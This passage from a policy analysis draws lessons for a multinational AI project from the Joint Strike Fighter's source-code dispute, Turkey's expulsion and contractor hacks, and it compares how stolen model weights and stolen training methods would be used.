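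The State Department granted an umbrella licence that let American companies share certain unclassified technical data with more than 200 suppliers in partner countries. The licence didn't cover classified information or some sensitive data on stealth, radar and propulsion, which needed separate approval. The programme needed over 400 export approvals and amendments in its early phase, and managers thought the next phase could need more than 1,000. One partner told GAO that licence delays had hurt its companies, partly because some American firms didn't want the paperwork that came with a foreign supplier.

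#### The dispute over source code

Source code is the form of a program that engineers read and change. The fighter runs a translated version, which is very hard to alter without the source code. A partner that lacks the source code can fly the fighter but may have to ask the United States whenever it wants to add a weapon or fix a fault.

*US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010) traces Britain's attempts to avoid this dependence. In 2005, the House of Commons Defence Committee said that Britain had to be able to maintain and upgrade the aircraft independently. It wanted assurances of this "before the programme is too far advanced" and questioned whether Britain should stay in the programme without them.

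In March 2006, Britain's procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that without the technology "we will not be able to buy these aircraft", according to Dawn's *UK, US lock horns over plane tech issue*. Britain planned to order 150 aircraft worth $21 billion. The Washington Times (2006) reported that without full access to the software, the fighters would effectively remain under American control and could be "switched off" without warning. FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reported that Australian officials also made their signature conditional on access to technology.

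President Bush and Prime Minister Blair then said in a joint statement that Britain would be able to "successfully operate, upgrade, employ, and maintain" the fighter, with details to follow, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brits Have Their Way, Partly*. The argument continued until 12 December, when Drayson signed up for the next phase. He said he had received the "necessary assurances" on technology transfer, according to *Lord Drayson signs joint strike fighter deal* (2006).

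Three years later, the programme's head of international affairs, Jon Schreiber, told Reuters that the United States would withhold the sensitive source code from every partner. "That includes everybody," he said, as quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* (2009). An American reprogramming facility would change the software and send new versions to everyone flying the aircraft. Hosted fine-tuning would leave a partner in an AI project similarly dependent on the host.

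Defense Industry Daily noted reports that the United States was backtracking, and Moore and colleagues say it reopened a settled dispute. But the published part of the joint statement promised the ability to upgrade the aircraft but did not promise possession of the code, so each government could claim to have kept to it. Britain's Ministry of Defence said only that it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to keep receiving what it required. Partners in an AI project could avoid this ambiguity by listing the exact files and permissions they will receive.

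Britain also had less bargaining power by 2009. It was building two aircraft carriers around the version of the fighter that can take off from a short deck and land vertically. Moore and colleagues note that if this version failed, Britain might have to redesign the ships, for example by adding catapults. The British firm BAE Systems was the programme's largest subcontractor. The Senate was considering a treaty to ease the arms trade between the two countries, and a congressional source warned that rejecting the fighter over source code would jeopardize their relationship, according to *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009).

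The restriction also had a drawback for the United States. Moore and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that European companies had begun to design products without parts subject to American arms-export rules. Some ran separate production lines with and without such parts. Companies were most likely to avoid an American part when it was only slightly better than its competitors, so a host with a large lead in AI could probably impose stricter terms than one whose partners had a good alternative.

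#### Expelling Turkey

In July 2019, the United States expelled Turkey from the programme, a rare example of a partner losing its place altogether. Turkey had begun receiving a Russian air-defence system, and the United States feared that the system could help Russia learn how to detect the fighter. The programme had to find new suppliers for hundreds of parts that Turkish companies made. Turkey's first aircraft were still in the United States, where its pilots were training, so the United States could keep the aircraft. If they had already been at a Turkish base, it could have stopped updates and spare parts but could not easily have recovered them.

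#### Thefts through contractors

In July 2016, hackers broke into a 50-person Australian aerospace firm, a defence subcontractor. They took about 30 gigabytes of data on the Joint Strike Fighter and other military projects, including material covered by American arms-export rules. Australia's signals intelligence agency learned of the breach only in November. An agency official said the attackers had gained "full, unfettered access" to the firm's systems, according to iTnews.

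The National Law Review reported that the Australian government described the data as commercially sensitive but not classified. This suggests that the compartments limited the loss, because a small supplier's network didn't contain the programme's most valuable secrets. But the government had an interest in playing down the theft, and a foreign engineer can learn a lot from a large collection of unclassified documents.

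The evidence about BAE Systems is weaker. Moore and colleagues cite a 2008 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, which warned that unauthorised access at BAE's sites and in its computers "may have" compromised advanced technology. The report mainly criticised the Pentagon for not checking carefully enough, so it is better evidence of poor supervision than of theft.

### How well the compartments worked

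| Project | How the secrets left | What the compartments achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | A spy in the British mission passed on what he learned at work | They kept most knowledge of plutonium production from him, but not the bomb design |
| URENCO | A subcontractor's employee saw documents above his clearance | Very little, because his employer bypassed them |
| Joint Strike Fighter | Hackers broke into a small supplier | They probably kept the classified technology out of reach |

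The secrets in these thefts leaked through individuals and a small company, and no partner government knowingly passed them to an outsider. This suggests that a joint AI project should check its partners' contractors as carefully as their ministries. The record may be misleading, however, because a government that misused shared technology would have good reason to hide it, and its allies might prefer not to expose it.

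Compartments worked best where people could do their jobs without knowing the secret. The Australian supplier presumably didn't need classified stealth data, but Fuchs had to learn how the bomb worked in order to work on it. Model weights are easier to protect in this respect, because researchers can use a hosted model without having the weights, and nobody could memorise a trillion numbers. Training methods are more like the bomb design, because the people who use them have to understand them.

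### Factories and computers

These projects are least comparable to model weights in what happens after a theft. Fuchs delivered the bomb design in June 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't start its first plutonium production reactor until June 1948 and tested the bomb 14 months later. Espionage saved it research, but it still needed uranium, reactors and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium. Pakistan also spent years turning Khan's drawings into working centrifuges. It had to buy unusual parts abroad, which gave other governments a chance to notice and tighten their export rules.

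Running stolen weights requires only computers, which many governments and companies already own. Export controls on chips are the nearest equivalent to controls on reactors and centrifuge parts, but they can't give the host a delay as long as the four years between Fuchs's report and the Soviet test.

The passage of time helps the host in another way, because a stolen model's lead over open models may last only months, even though the model keeps its abilities. A bomb design stays dangerous after someone invents a better one. The same is true of enrichment technology. Khan's network was still selling centrifuges based on 1970s European designs around the turn of the century, and they could still enrich uranium.

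The nuclear cases are therefore a better guide to the theft of training methods than to the theft of weights. Like Khan's centrifuge designs, a training method can stay useful for years, but the thief needs a large and expensive facility to use it, which for a training method is a training cluster.
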